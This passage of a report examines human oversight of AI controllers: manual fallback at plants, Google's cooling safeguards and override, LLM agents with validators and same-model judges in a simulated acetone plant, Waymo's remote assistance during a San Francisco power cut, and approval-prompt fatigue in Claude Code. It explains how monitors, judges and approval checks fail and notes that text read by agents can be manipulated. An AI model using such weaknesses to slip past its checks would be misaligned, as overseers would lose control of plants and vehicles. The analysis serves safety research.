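The position looks worse from the 15% figure alone than from the full set of answers. Almost half of the respondents thought their organisations could operate manually at least partly, and apparently few thought they could not do so at all. The largest group did not know. Some of these respondents may work at plants that could cope well, and some may have jobs that don't involve running the process.

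Ignorance is still a problem if the people in charge of a recovery share it. In the words of Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey, "An untested assumption is not a capability." A crew that discovers during an outage that a hand crank is missing loses hours that a practice drill could have saved.

The same caution applies to the 15% figure. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) adds that SANS sells security training and that seven security companies sponsored the survey. SANS and the sponsors benefit if owners worry about attacks, although it is less obvious how they would benefit from low confidence in manual operation. The survey also covers industry in general, so the share may differ among electricity companies.

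Senior executives were much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if attackers completely compromised the office network, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the leaders answered a different question and SANS did not publish how many took part. But only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests, so their confidence does not seem to come from testing.

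Even 48 hours may be too short, because 31% of the ransomware incidents in the main survey kept a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days, and 11% did so for one to three months.

### How fast the ability is disappearing

Nobody seems to have measured the decline consistently. In its 2023 survey, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running at reduced capacity or by hand. That figure is not directly comparable with the 15% in 2026, because a plant can easily have such a plan and still be unable to sustain safe production for more than two days. In a survey of water and wastewater professionals, SANS found that 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually, while 39% could not or were unsure. Waterworks may find this easier than other plants because water moves slowly and many valves have handwheels.

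The surveys show that many owners have a weak fallback today, but not how quickly it weakened. The three main causes probably work at different speeds.

Owners have already removed staff from many sites. CERT Polska describes remote management as typical for the substations at Polish wind and solar farms, and there is little reason to station a person at each one on an ordinary day. People may still be able to operate the equipment by hand, but they have to travel to it first. An owner can restore staffing fairly quickly by hiring or borrowing crews, if enough trained people exist.

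Skills disappear as people retire or stop practising. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence. An AI agent could speed up this loss by taking over the routine work through which new operators learn how the plant behaves. CISA and its partners have warned about this loss of manual skill. It may go unnoticed for years because the agent performs well.

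Equipment changes more slowly, but the loss is harder to reverse. An old breaker with a lever may stay in service for decades, but its replacement may have only an electronic control panel. Some newer technology never had a manual equivalent. For example, a technician on site can't shape a solar inverter's output by hand and can only connect it, disconnect it or choose one of its automatic modes.

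Owners who follow security advice carelessly may even lose their hand controls. John Strand, who runs a security company, told The IT Nerd that many industrial systems have been running for decades and can't easily be replaced or isolated. These systems are often hard to defend, but they may also be the ones that still have levers and handwheels. An owner who replaces them to improve security should order the new equipment with hand controls, because adding them later will probably cost far more.

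Dependence on suppliers adds to the difficulty. SANS asked what would happen if an organisation's main automation supplier vanished overnight, and 58% of respondents said they would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year. Only 10% thought they could operate indefinitely. The answers suggest that few plants can run without their original control equipment, although the question didn't ask about working by hand.

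### Whether manual operation is too slow or too expensive

Some engineers would object that a modern grid can't rely on people as a backup. Field crews can't compensate for weather-driven changes in wind and solar output, keep thousands of small generators in balance with demand, or isolate a short circuit in a fraction of a second, as protection equipment must.

That is a good argument for keeping the automation, and people can operate the system manually with it in place. The relays that isolate faults act locally and can keep working without the control room, provided the attack has not damaged them. The Polish farms also kept generating without their remote links. People then have to do only the slower jobs, such as checking equipment, reconnecting customers and restarting what has stopped. In Ukraine, those jobs took a few hours in 2015 and began within half an hour in 2016.

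SANS and E-ISAC describe the Ukrainian companies' distribution systems as automated enough for operators to open breakers remotely at many substations. The companies also had manual control, which they could use after losing remote control.

The objection is stronger for larger attacks. With the ten crews in the earlier example, restoring 300 substations would take 30 hours instead of three, even if the crews worked without rest. They would also have to keep running the substations by hand until engineers repaired the remote links. Neither country has shown that this would work across a whole grid, and restarting a grid that has lost all power is a different and harder job.

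Having crews practise at substations takes far less labour than staffing the sites permanently. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Thirty substations would need 126 people, and few owners would pay that many to wait for a possible attack. If two people instead practised at each substation for one day a year, they would use 60 working days in total. Most electricity companies already employ crews for storms and maintenance, so the added cost would mainly be for drills, spare parts and hand controls on new equipment.

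An owner could save money by letting an AI agent run the network and then cutting those crews. In most years the cuts would seem to do no harm, because the agent would do the daily work and the breakers would rarely need a visit. But the owner would have removed both the people who watch the system and the people who repair it, so a mistake by the agent would be more likely to go unnoticed and would take longer to fix.

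Testing seems to help, although the evidence is organisations' own estimates of how fast they would recover. Of those that test their plans at least once a year and fully include industrial equipment in them, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Well-run organisations may simply be more likely both to prepare this way and to expect a fast recovery. Hinton cites a finding by the data-recovery company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

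Few owners do this much. Only 29% of organisations test at least annually, and 16% have never formally tested. The leaders in the separate survey said 83% of their drills require the office network's security staff to attend, but only 58% require the plant managers, engineers and operators who would have to run the equipment by hand.

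## Data-centre cooling: an AI system given direct control by its owner

By August 2018, Google had given an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations, and the operators told the developers that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar energy savings without doing that work by hand. Google therefore removed a human checkpoint deliberately and had time to plan what would replace it.

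### From advice to control

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a data centre removes with pumps, chillers and cooling towers. The most efficient settings change with the weather, and the machines affect one another in ways that are hard to capture in fixed rules. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2016), trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficient a building would be under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within operating limits. In tests at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

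The percentage saving for the whole building was smaller. DeepMind equates the 40% cut in cooling energy with a 15% cut in overhead, which is the energy a data centre uses for everything except its computers. This suggests that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. If the computers used 100 megawatts and everything else used 12, the saving would be 1.8 megawatts, or about 1.6% of the total.

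*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the later version. Every five minutes, the system sends a snapshot of the sensor readings to the cloud, where neural networks predict how much energy different combinations of actions would use. It picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety limits. The local control system then checks the chosen actions and carries them out.

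That makes 288 decisions a day. At two minutes each, checking and entering them would take an operator 9.6 hours a day. The operators complained about this workload, but we can't tell from their complaint whether their checks had ever caught a bad recommendation.

Over nine months of direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. The 2016 figure of 40% was higher, but it came from tests at one data centre, while the 30% is an average. Google had also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

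### The eight safeguards

Google published eight safeguards for the direct version. Only the last clearly depends on a person acting at the time.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Discard actions in which the system has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the local system's own limits |
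| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system in contact with the site |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Moves to a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling when AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time and overrules the AI system |

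Gamble and Gao call the operators' ability to exit AI control the most important safeguard. The local check looks at least as valuable, because it acts before a command takes effect and works even if nobody is watching. It also runs at the site, so an error in the cloud software should not disable it.

The two layers of verification could still fail together. Neither would stop a danger that the people who wrote both sets of limits had overlooked, and a faulty thermometer could cause both to fail. The uncertainty estimates have a similar weakness, because networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

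The override is easier to use than most emergency takeovers because the operator doesn't have to run the chillers by hand; ordinary automation takes over, using the on-site rules the industry relied on before AI control. An owner can copy this arrangement only where a conventional controller already does the job well enough.

Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators took over or the automatic failover activated, so an analyst could not estimate how likely either is to fail. The system's good record is also limited evidence that similar control would be safe in more dangerous plants, because a serious cooling failure could shut down online services that many people need but would not release toxic gas or burst a reactor.

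It is unclear whether the 2018 system is still running. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the average ratio of total energy to computing energy in its data centres as 1.09 in 2025, compared with 1.54 in an industry survey. The page doesn't mention AI control of cooling, and efficient buildings could account for much of the difference.

### A successor in two commercial buildings

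DeepMind and Google later tested a similar system outside their own data centres, with the building-controls company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month trials at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system used reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good results, in this case lower energy use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as confirmed uses of the method but leaves out Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres.

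The AI system and Trane's ordinary controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI system used 9% less energy than the ordinary controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the comfort and safety limits about as often.

Those limits were difficult to write down because building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list them all in advance. The final version had 59 limits on what the system could do and 24 on the conditions that its actions could produce. The software could guarantee that it would meet the first kind, but it could only predict whether it would meet the second, because those conditions also depended on things like the weather. Some limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action, so the team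 had to relax them.

An early version also looked accurate while ignoring the effects of its own actions. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks could predict its results from the other sensor readings alone. The ordinary measure of prediction error didn't reveal the problem, but the researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predictions with what cooling engineers expected. An owner who accepts an AI controller because it predicts past data well could easily miss this.

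In one case, the system found that a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe. The pipe had a limit of 45°F (7.2°C), so the system set the chiller to 47°F and got water at 45°F. This was efficient, but an operator could reasonably take such a setting for a mistake. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would make the water too warm until the system adapted. The system also experimented deliberately, choosing an action that looked promising but uncertain, within its limits, in about 5% of its decisions, or 14 a day.

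Luo and colleagues made AI control easier to end than to resume. The building returned to ordinary control automatically if the AI system broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either DeepMind or Trane could also end AI control if they were uncomfortable with its choices. Resuming it required a person at Trane to flip a switch, whereas a Therac-25 operator could resume treatment with one keystroke.

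### What changes with a language model

These cooling systems choose numbers from a defined range. An AI agent built on a language model can also read alarm messages, operating procedures and plant diagrams, then suggest a response that no engineer programmed in advance. This could help with the unusual faults that plants still rely on people to handle.

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) nonetheless consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers. A model may give different answers to the same question, name equipment that doesn't exist, or call for something a valve can't do. Reading text also creates a security risk, because someone who can alter the text may be able to influence the agent.

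Designers usually let the agent propose actions, such as starting a spare pump, but not carry them out. A simulation of the plant, often called a digital twin, estimates what each action would do, and a separate validator then accepts or rejects it. If the validator rejects an action, it returns the reason so that the agent can try again. After a fixed number of attempts, or when time runs out, control passes to a fallback.

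The fallback differs between designs, which matters for safety. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the plant's safety system takes over if no safe plan is ready in time. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, allow either a cautious automatic policy or a human operator to take over. The operator would receive a problem that the agent had already failed to solve, with less time than the agent had at the start.

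### Tuning a controller or moving the actuator

A language model can either adjust the setpoint of a proven controller or command the heater, valve or motor directly. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends the first. The model changes the setpoint every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller adjusts the equipment many times a second to keep the process stable. If the model fails to answer, the controller keeps using the last setpoint.

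The benefit can be expressed as a limit on how far the model's errors can spread:

error in the command to the actuator ≤ L × error in the model's setting

L is the controller's sensitivity to that setting. If each degree of error in a temperature target moves a valve by at most 3 percentage points, an error of 4 degrees moves it by at most 12. This helps only if something limits the model's error, because a fabricated number could be any size. A fixed range for the setpoint limits that error. Even so, Du and Chan say the field's central open problem is the widespread lack of formal proofs that such systems remain stable.

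When a model commands an actuator directly, no separate controller can catch its errors before they affect the equipment. Vyas and Mercangöz tested direct control on small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, with GPT-3.5 choosing the heaters' power. Its average temperature error was about a third larger than a conventional controller's on the real heaters, and about three times as large in a simulation. With the real heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to decide, and once took 73. The heaters kept warming or cooling during that time, so its temperature readings went out of date.

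The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones would probably calculate better. But even a better calculation comes too late if the process changes before the model finishes it. The conventional controller does not have this problem, which is a good reason to keep it however capable the model becomes.

### Five hundred runs on a simulated chemical plant

The most detailed recent test of such an agent, in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), used a simulated plant that makes acetone, a common solvent. The plant had eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions that the agents could not change or bypass. The agents could adjust setpoints, change the production rate, start spare pumps and request emergency cooling or venting.

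The researchers created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a leak or a biased pressure sensor. They compared five ways of checking the agent's proposals, using four language models. They ran one model through two versions of the test, for a total of 500 runs.

Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows the results for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, when it could make a new decision every five minutes. The savings are calculated from invented prices and are relative to running without an agent.

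| Check on the agent's proposals | Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the command was valid | 9 | $179,000 |
| A second call to the same model, acting as judge | 11 | $135,000 |
| A 30-minute simulation | 5 | $260,000 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure | 5 | $259,000 |
| Fixed rules and a 30-minute simulation | 6 | $237,000 |

The fixed rules and the simulation both helped, but the judge did not. It approved some actions that preceded a stop and rejected others that might have prevented one. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, also did worse with a judge, stopping the plant 15 times compared with 13 without one and 7 with fixed rules. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. Even so, a judge built on the same model as the agent may well share the agent's mistakes, and an owner should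 not count it as an independent protection layer without evidence.

In this experiment, a plant stop usually means that the safety system shut the plant down as intended. The results therefore show how well an agent can avoid lost production, but are much weaker evidence about explosions. They also suggest how much an agent might reduce the demand on the safety system. In the best runs, stops fell from 18 to 5, a factor of 3.6, while analysts usually credit a human operator with a factor of ten. This comparison is rough because the researchers chose the faults and did not test human operators on them. In four scenarios, they found no single action that would have kept the plant running.

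The conditions also favoured the agents. The simulation used to check their proposals was an exact copy of the simulated plant, which no owner of a real plant would have. The simulated plant also paused while the agent was deciding, so readings could not become outdated, which had been a problem with the heaters. But the models were small and far less capable than the best available in late 2026.

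The safety system stopped the simulated plant 6.9 minutes after one pump failed. In a separate test, the monitoring software needed about two minutes to confirm that fault, which would leave less than five minutes to choose and carry out an action. Under the rules of Bridges and colleagues, a human operator would get no credit here, because half of 6.9 minutes is less than the five they require. In a real plant, an agent might be fast enough, but probably not if a person first had to read and approve its plan.

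### What the guidance and the law require

In joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. They also conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of AI performance, and be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual operation.

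The cooling systems follow much of this advice. They have limits and revert automatically to a conventional controller. They fit less well with the recommendation to send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. A cloud system that controls chillers every five minutes needs a way to send commands into that network, and an intruder might use the same route.

The rule on safety decisions can apply even to an agent that cannot touch the safety system, like the one in the acetone test. If the safety file counts an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard, an agent that takes over that response is making a safety decision, even when its task is to keep the plant running. The owner should then stop counting that response as a safeguard, or show that a person can still respond.

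The guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it safely. A controller that only saves energy may fall outside this category. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest.

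Both texts assume that a competent person will be available, but a stop button satisfies part of the rule even if the operator no longer knows when to press it.

### Whether the operator can still take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they could not automate, which are often the hardest. Operators then get little practice until something goes wrong, when they may need more skill than before.

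She argued that operators lose the physical and mental skill of controlling the process and stop keeping an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. An operator called in to take over a column must first work out how it is behaving, which someone who had been adjusting it all morning would already know. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that the fault becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate.

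A more reliable AI system causes fewer emergencies, but it also gives crews less practice at taking over, so they are less prepared for each one. Suppose AI control fails once every 200 days and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then faces a real takeover about once every three years. If the system becomes ten times as reliable, the time between takeovers grows to about 27 years for each crew, which is most of a career.

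To preserve operators' skills, CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses, and they argue that keeping a human in the loop maintains operators' training. The checks are a sound recommendation because they give operators independent information. Whether being in the loop maintains their training depends on what they do there. Approving an agent's actions can become a habit, and it doesn't give operators practice in running the plant.

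Operators can also learn from AI advice. Google's operators learned from the early system to spread the cooling load across more equipment, and one was impressed by how the later version used cold winter weather. But these lessons concern efficiency in normal conditions, and an operator needs different knowledge when a pump fails. Neither Bainbridge nor the joint guidance measures how quickly operators lose skill, so an owner can't use them to calculate how much practice is enough.

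Google's design partly avoids the problem by returning control to conventional automation before anyone has to operate the cooling by hand. That automation can deteriorate too, if nobody updates its rules after the equipment changes. In the trials with Trane, the ordinary controller ran the building on alternate days, so staff would have noticed if it had stopped working properly. An owner could keep a little of that benefit by using the ordinary controller one day in every 14, which would reduce a 13% energy saving to about 12%.

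Bainbridge suggested something similar for people, such as a short period of hands-on control in each shift. This is reasonable for a cooling plant on a mild day. It is riskier for a chemical reactor, and practising in normal conditions doesn't prepare anyone for rare faults. A simulator like the one in the acetone test could provide safe practice with rare faults, but only those somebody had thought to include.

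## Waymo: cars without drivers and the people who assist them remotely

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, has gone further than Google did in its data centres. Its cars drive among pedestrians and other traffic with nobody on board ready to take over. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, the largest public record of AI moving heavy machinery among people. They have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which suggests that removing humans does not always raise risk. Most of the problems have come from faults that affect many cars at once.

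### Who drives and who advises

Software in the car does all the steering and braking. When it encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote employee, who might suggest a path around an obstacle or check whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Waymo says in a February 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), that these employees don't steer the cars or watch them continuously, and that the software can reject their advice. An answer takes seconds on average, and the software usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

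About 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November.

The remote staff therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo doesn't claim they can. They learn of a problem only if the software sends a request, presumably see the street mainly through the car's own cameras, and can't brake. They can also introduce errors. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites this finding by US accident investigators as a reason to doubt that the software will reliably reject bad advice. None of the seven companies the senator questioned would disclose how often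 remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much Waymo's safety record depends on them.

### What the crash record measures

Waymo counts every injury crash involving contact with one of its driverless cars, whoever was at fault, unless the car was waiting in a valid parking space. It then estimates how many such crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo bases this estimate on police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

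| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All types (calculated from the published rates) | About 1,023 | About 182 |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |

That is 82% fewer injury crashes. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 95%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

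The comparison group is easier to criticise because it includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, and many old cars. A sober taxi driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than cars built between 2018 and 2021, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages. The age of the cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, although the study doesn't separate out the worst drivers.

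Waymo's safety record is large, but outside scrutiny of it is limited. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the US road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and supports the general finding. However, Waymo lists the institute's research chief among its safety research partners, so the institute isn't entirely independent of Waymo. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

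The data are incomplete for the rarest harms. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At the US average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over this distance. A disaster that happens once in several decades could be missing from the record because the cars haven't been on the road long enough. The count also leaves out harm without contact, such as a crash between two other vehicles swerving around a stopped Waymo, or a patient waiting longer because a Waymo is blocking an ambulance.

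Even with those gaps, an 82% reduction is too large to dismiss. Drivers both prevent and cause accidents, and on city streets they evidently caused more than they prevented. Waymo attributes its advantage to removing distraction, fatigue and impairment. However, remote staff were working throughout, so the record is evidence for removing the driver while keeping some people available to assist.

### One fault in thousands of cars

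Waymo's cars share software, so they can repeat an error wherever the same conditions arise. Human drivers make many different mistakes, and one driver's lapse doesn't usually make another driver more likely to have the same one.

Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area five times on 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). A recall followed in June because the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put the number of affected vehicles at 3,871.

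In May, Waymo took its cars off freeways in four metropolitan areas, a day after suspending all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods (SFist, 2026). Freeway rides later resumed. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had continued despite corrective steps after the May incidents, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

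Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a fix, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

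Remote staff could do little about this kind of fault. If the software doesn't recognise a closed lane, it won't send them a question about it, and nobody is watching the car. The supervisors at Buncefield similarly had time to act but no sign that they needed to.

A company can correct a shared fault in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers, but the freeway incidents show that an update may not work. Waymo's correction for school buses may not have worked either. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could move off while the bus was still signalling them to stop. It had already finished installing the correction on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed, according to The Machine Record's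 *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

None of this contradicts the crash record, which doesn't cover freeways. A fleet can have fewer accidents in total while more of its failures happen together. That matters because ambulances, tow trucks and remote staff can usually handle problems spread over time more easily than the same number in one evening.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee first. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests had created a backlog and added to congestion.

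Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a January filing to California's utilities commission. It detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. At about 3 pm it began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and together stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

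That last figure counts stops, about two per car, and Waymo attributes some of them to ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes it as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the rest, about 60 in all.

The city describes more serious consequences than Waymo does. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cars moved by emergency crews, and that it could not speculate about the crews' wider experience. According to the transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing in March that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold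 to Waymo's emergency hotline. Waymo accepted responsibility there for the "communication gaps", but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

City officials and Waymo do agree that there were more requests than the available staff could answer. In the letter to the senator, Waymo presents remote advice as optional, but in the filing it says that cars requesting confirmation at a dark signal wait until somebody answers. At those intersections, the cars effectively needed permission to proceed.

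Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had problems. The timeline partly supports him. Waymo had about five hours' notice of dark signals, but it reports no notable difficulty during most of that time.

### Why enough help for one car may be too little for hundreds

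Suppose a remote employee takes 30 seconds to answer a request. If 500 cars send requests at the same moment and 20 employees are free, the last car waits twelve and a half minutes. Answering all 500 within a minute would take 250 free employees, more than three times the number Waymo had on duty worldwide in February, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

The actual delay also depends on how the company manages the queue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the power cut, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound. Some Waymo cars were blocking others, so a car might remain stuck behind another even after an employee had answered its question. Smith was speculating about the cause, but pictures from that day showed the blocked cars.

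Waymo's main remedy was to make the cars depend less on people. It can now mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. It also added an alarm for sudden surges in requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment. The rule probably caused few problems when the fleet was small, but in the power cut this human checkpoint caused much of the disruption. Removing it seems reasonable after 7,000 successful crossings, although some errors that remote staff might have caught will now be missed.

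### Whether a stopped car is safe

Waymo's cars are meant to find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. During the power cut, many apparently were still connected but got no answer from the staff, so they waited in the road. Smith argues that a car has not reached a safe state if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He would question whether such a car should count as fully driverless.

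The crash record raises some concern about stopping in traffic. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, much less than other types, and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo's published totals include crashes in which somebody hits one of its stopped cars, but don't show how many there were.

A stationary car is usually safer than one that drives on without confirming that the way is clear. The larger danger is hundreds of cars stopping at once, particularly if people are trying to leave the city. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

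California has since tightened its rules. From July 2026, state law requires companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Both rules address failures seen in December, but a car blocked by other traffic can't obey an order to leave within two minutes.

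### How far this applies to plants and grids

The 82% figure doesn't justify replacing a chemical plant's control-room operator with an AI agent. Waymo took people out of the innermost control loop, where a moment's inattention can kill. Chemical plants automated that loop long ago, and their operators mostly supervise, so removing them would prevent fewer slips and take away more of the ability to handle unusual faults. Plants also vary far more than Waymo's cars do, so an owner would struggle to gather comparable evidence before relying on the agent.

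The staffing problem carries over more directly. One engineer could plausibly supervise AI agents at 40 pumping stations from a remote centre, as long as the stations need help at different times. A storm or regional power cut would make many stations need help at once, and might also cut the centre's communications. The number of stations each engineer can handle on a normal day is a poor guide to whether the arrangement would work in such an emergency.

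Stopping is the part of Waymo's approach that is hardest to apply to other machinery. The refinery at Petro Rabigh could shut down safely, and many factories can do the same at some cost. On a power grid, disconnecting may protect a single generator, but if many disconnect at once, they may cause a blackout. The 30 Polish wind and solar farms supplied too little of the power to cause one, but a larger group might.

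Some processes have no safe way to wait. At the Braskereidfoss dam in Norway, the river kept rising against gates that had failed to open. If an AI agent at such a dam has to ask a remote engineer before opening a gate, the request needs a deadline. If the engineer hasn't answered by then, a local mechanism such as a float switch opens the gate.

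## Approval prompts and unplanned actions by AI agents

If an AI agent at a dam needs approval to open a gate, someone has to answer each request sensibly and in time. Programmers have the most experience answering such requests. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally prompted users by default to approve each command or file change. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with an automated check for most individual and team subscribers, partly because users were approving nearly everything.

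### How often people say yes

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is reading requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects those 10 and another 290 that are harmless but unnecessary. A careless reviewer rejects 300 at random and catches, on average, 0.3 of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. A perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9%.

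An owner needs to know what share of dangerous requests the reviewer stops and how many harmless ones the reviewer delays. Ordinary records don't show this, because nobody has marked which requests were dangerous. To measure it, somebody has to plant dangerous requests or have experts label a sample of real ones.

Other figures do suggest that prompts wear people down. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off, which removes the checkpoint. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This shows that they are paying attention, though not how often they catch something dangerous, since they may just prefer another approach. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Similarly, an operator may have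 more to contribute when deciding whether to slow a pump tonight than when approving each of 40 speed changes.

### A test with planted commands

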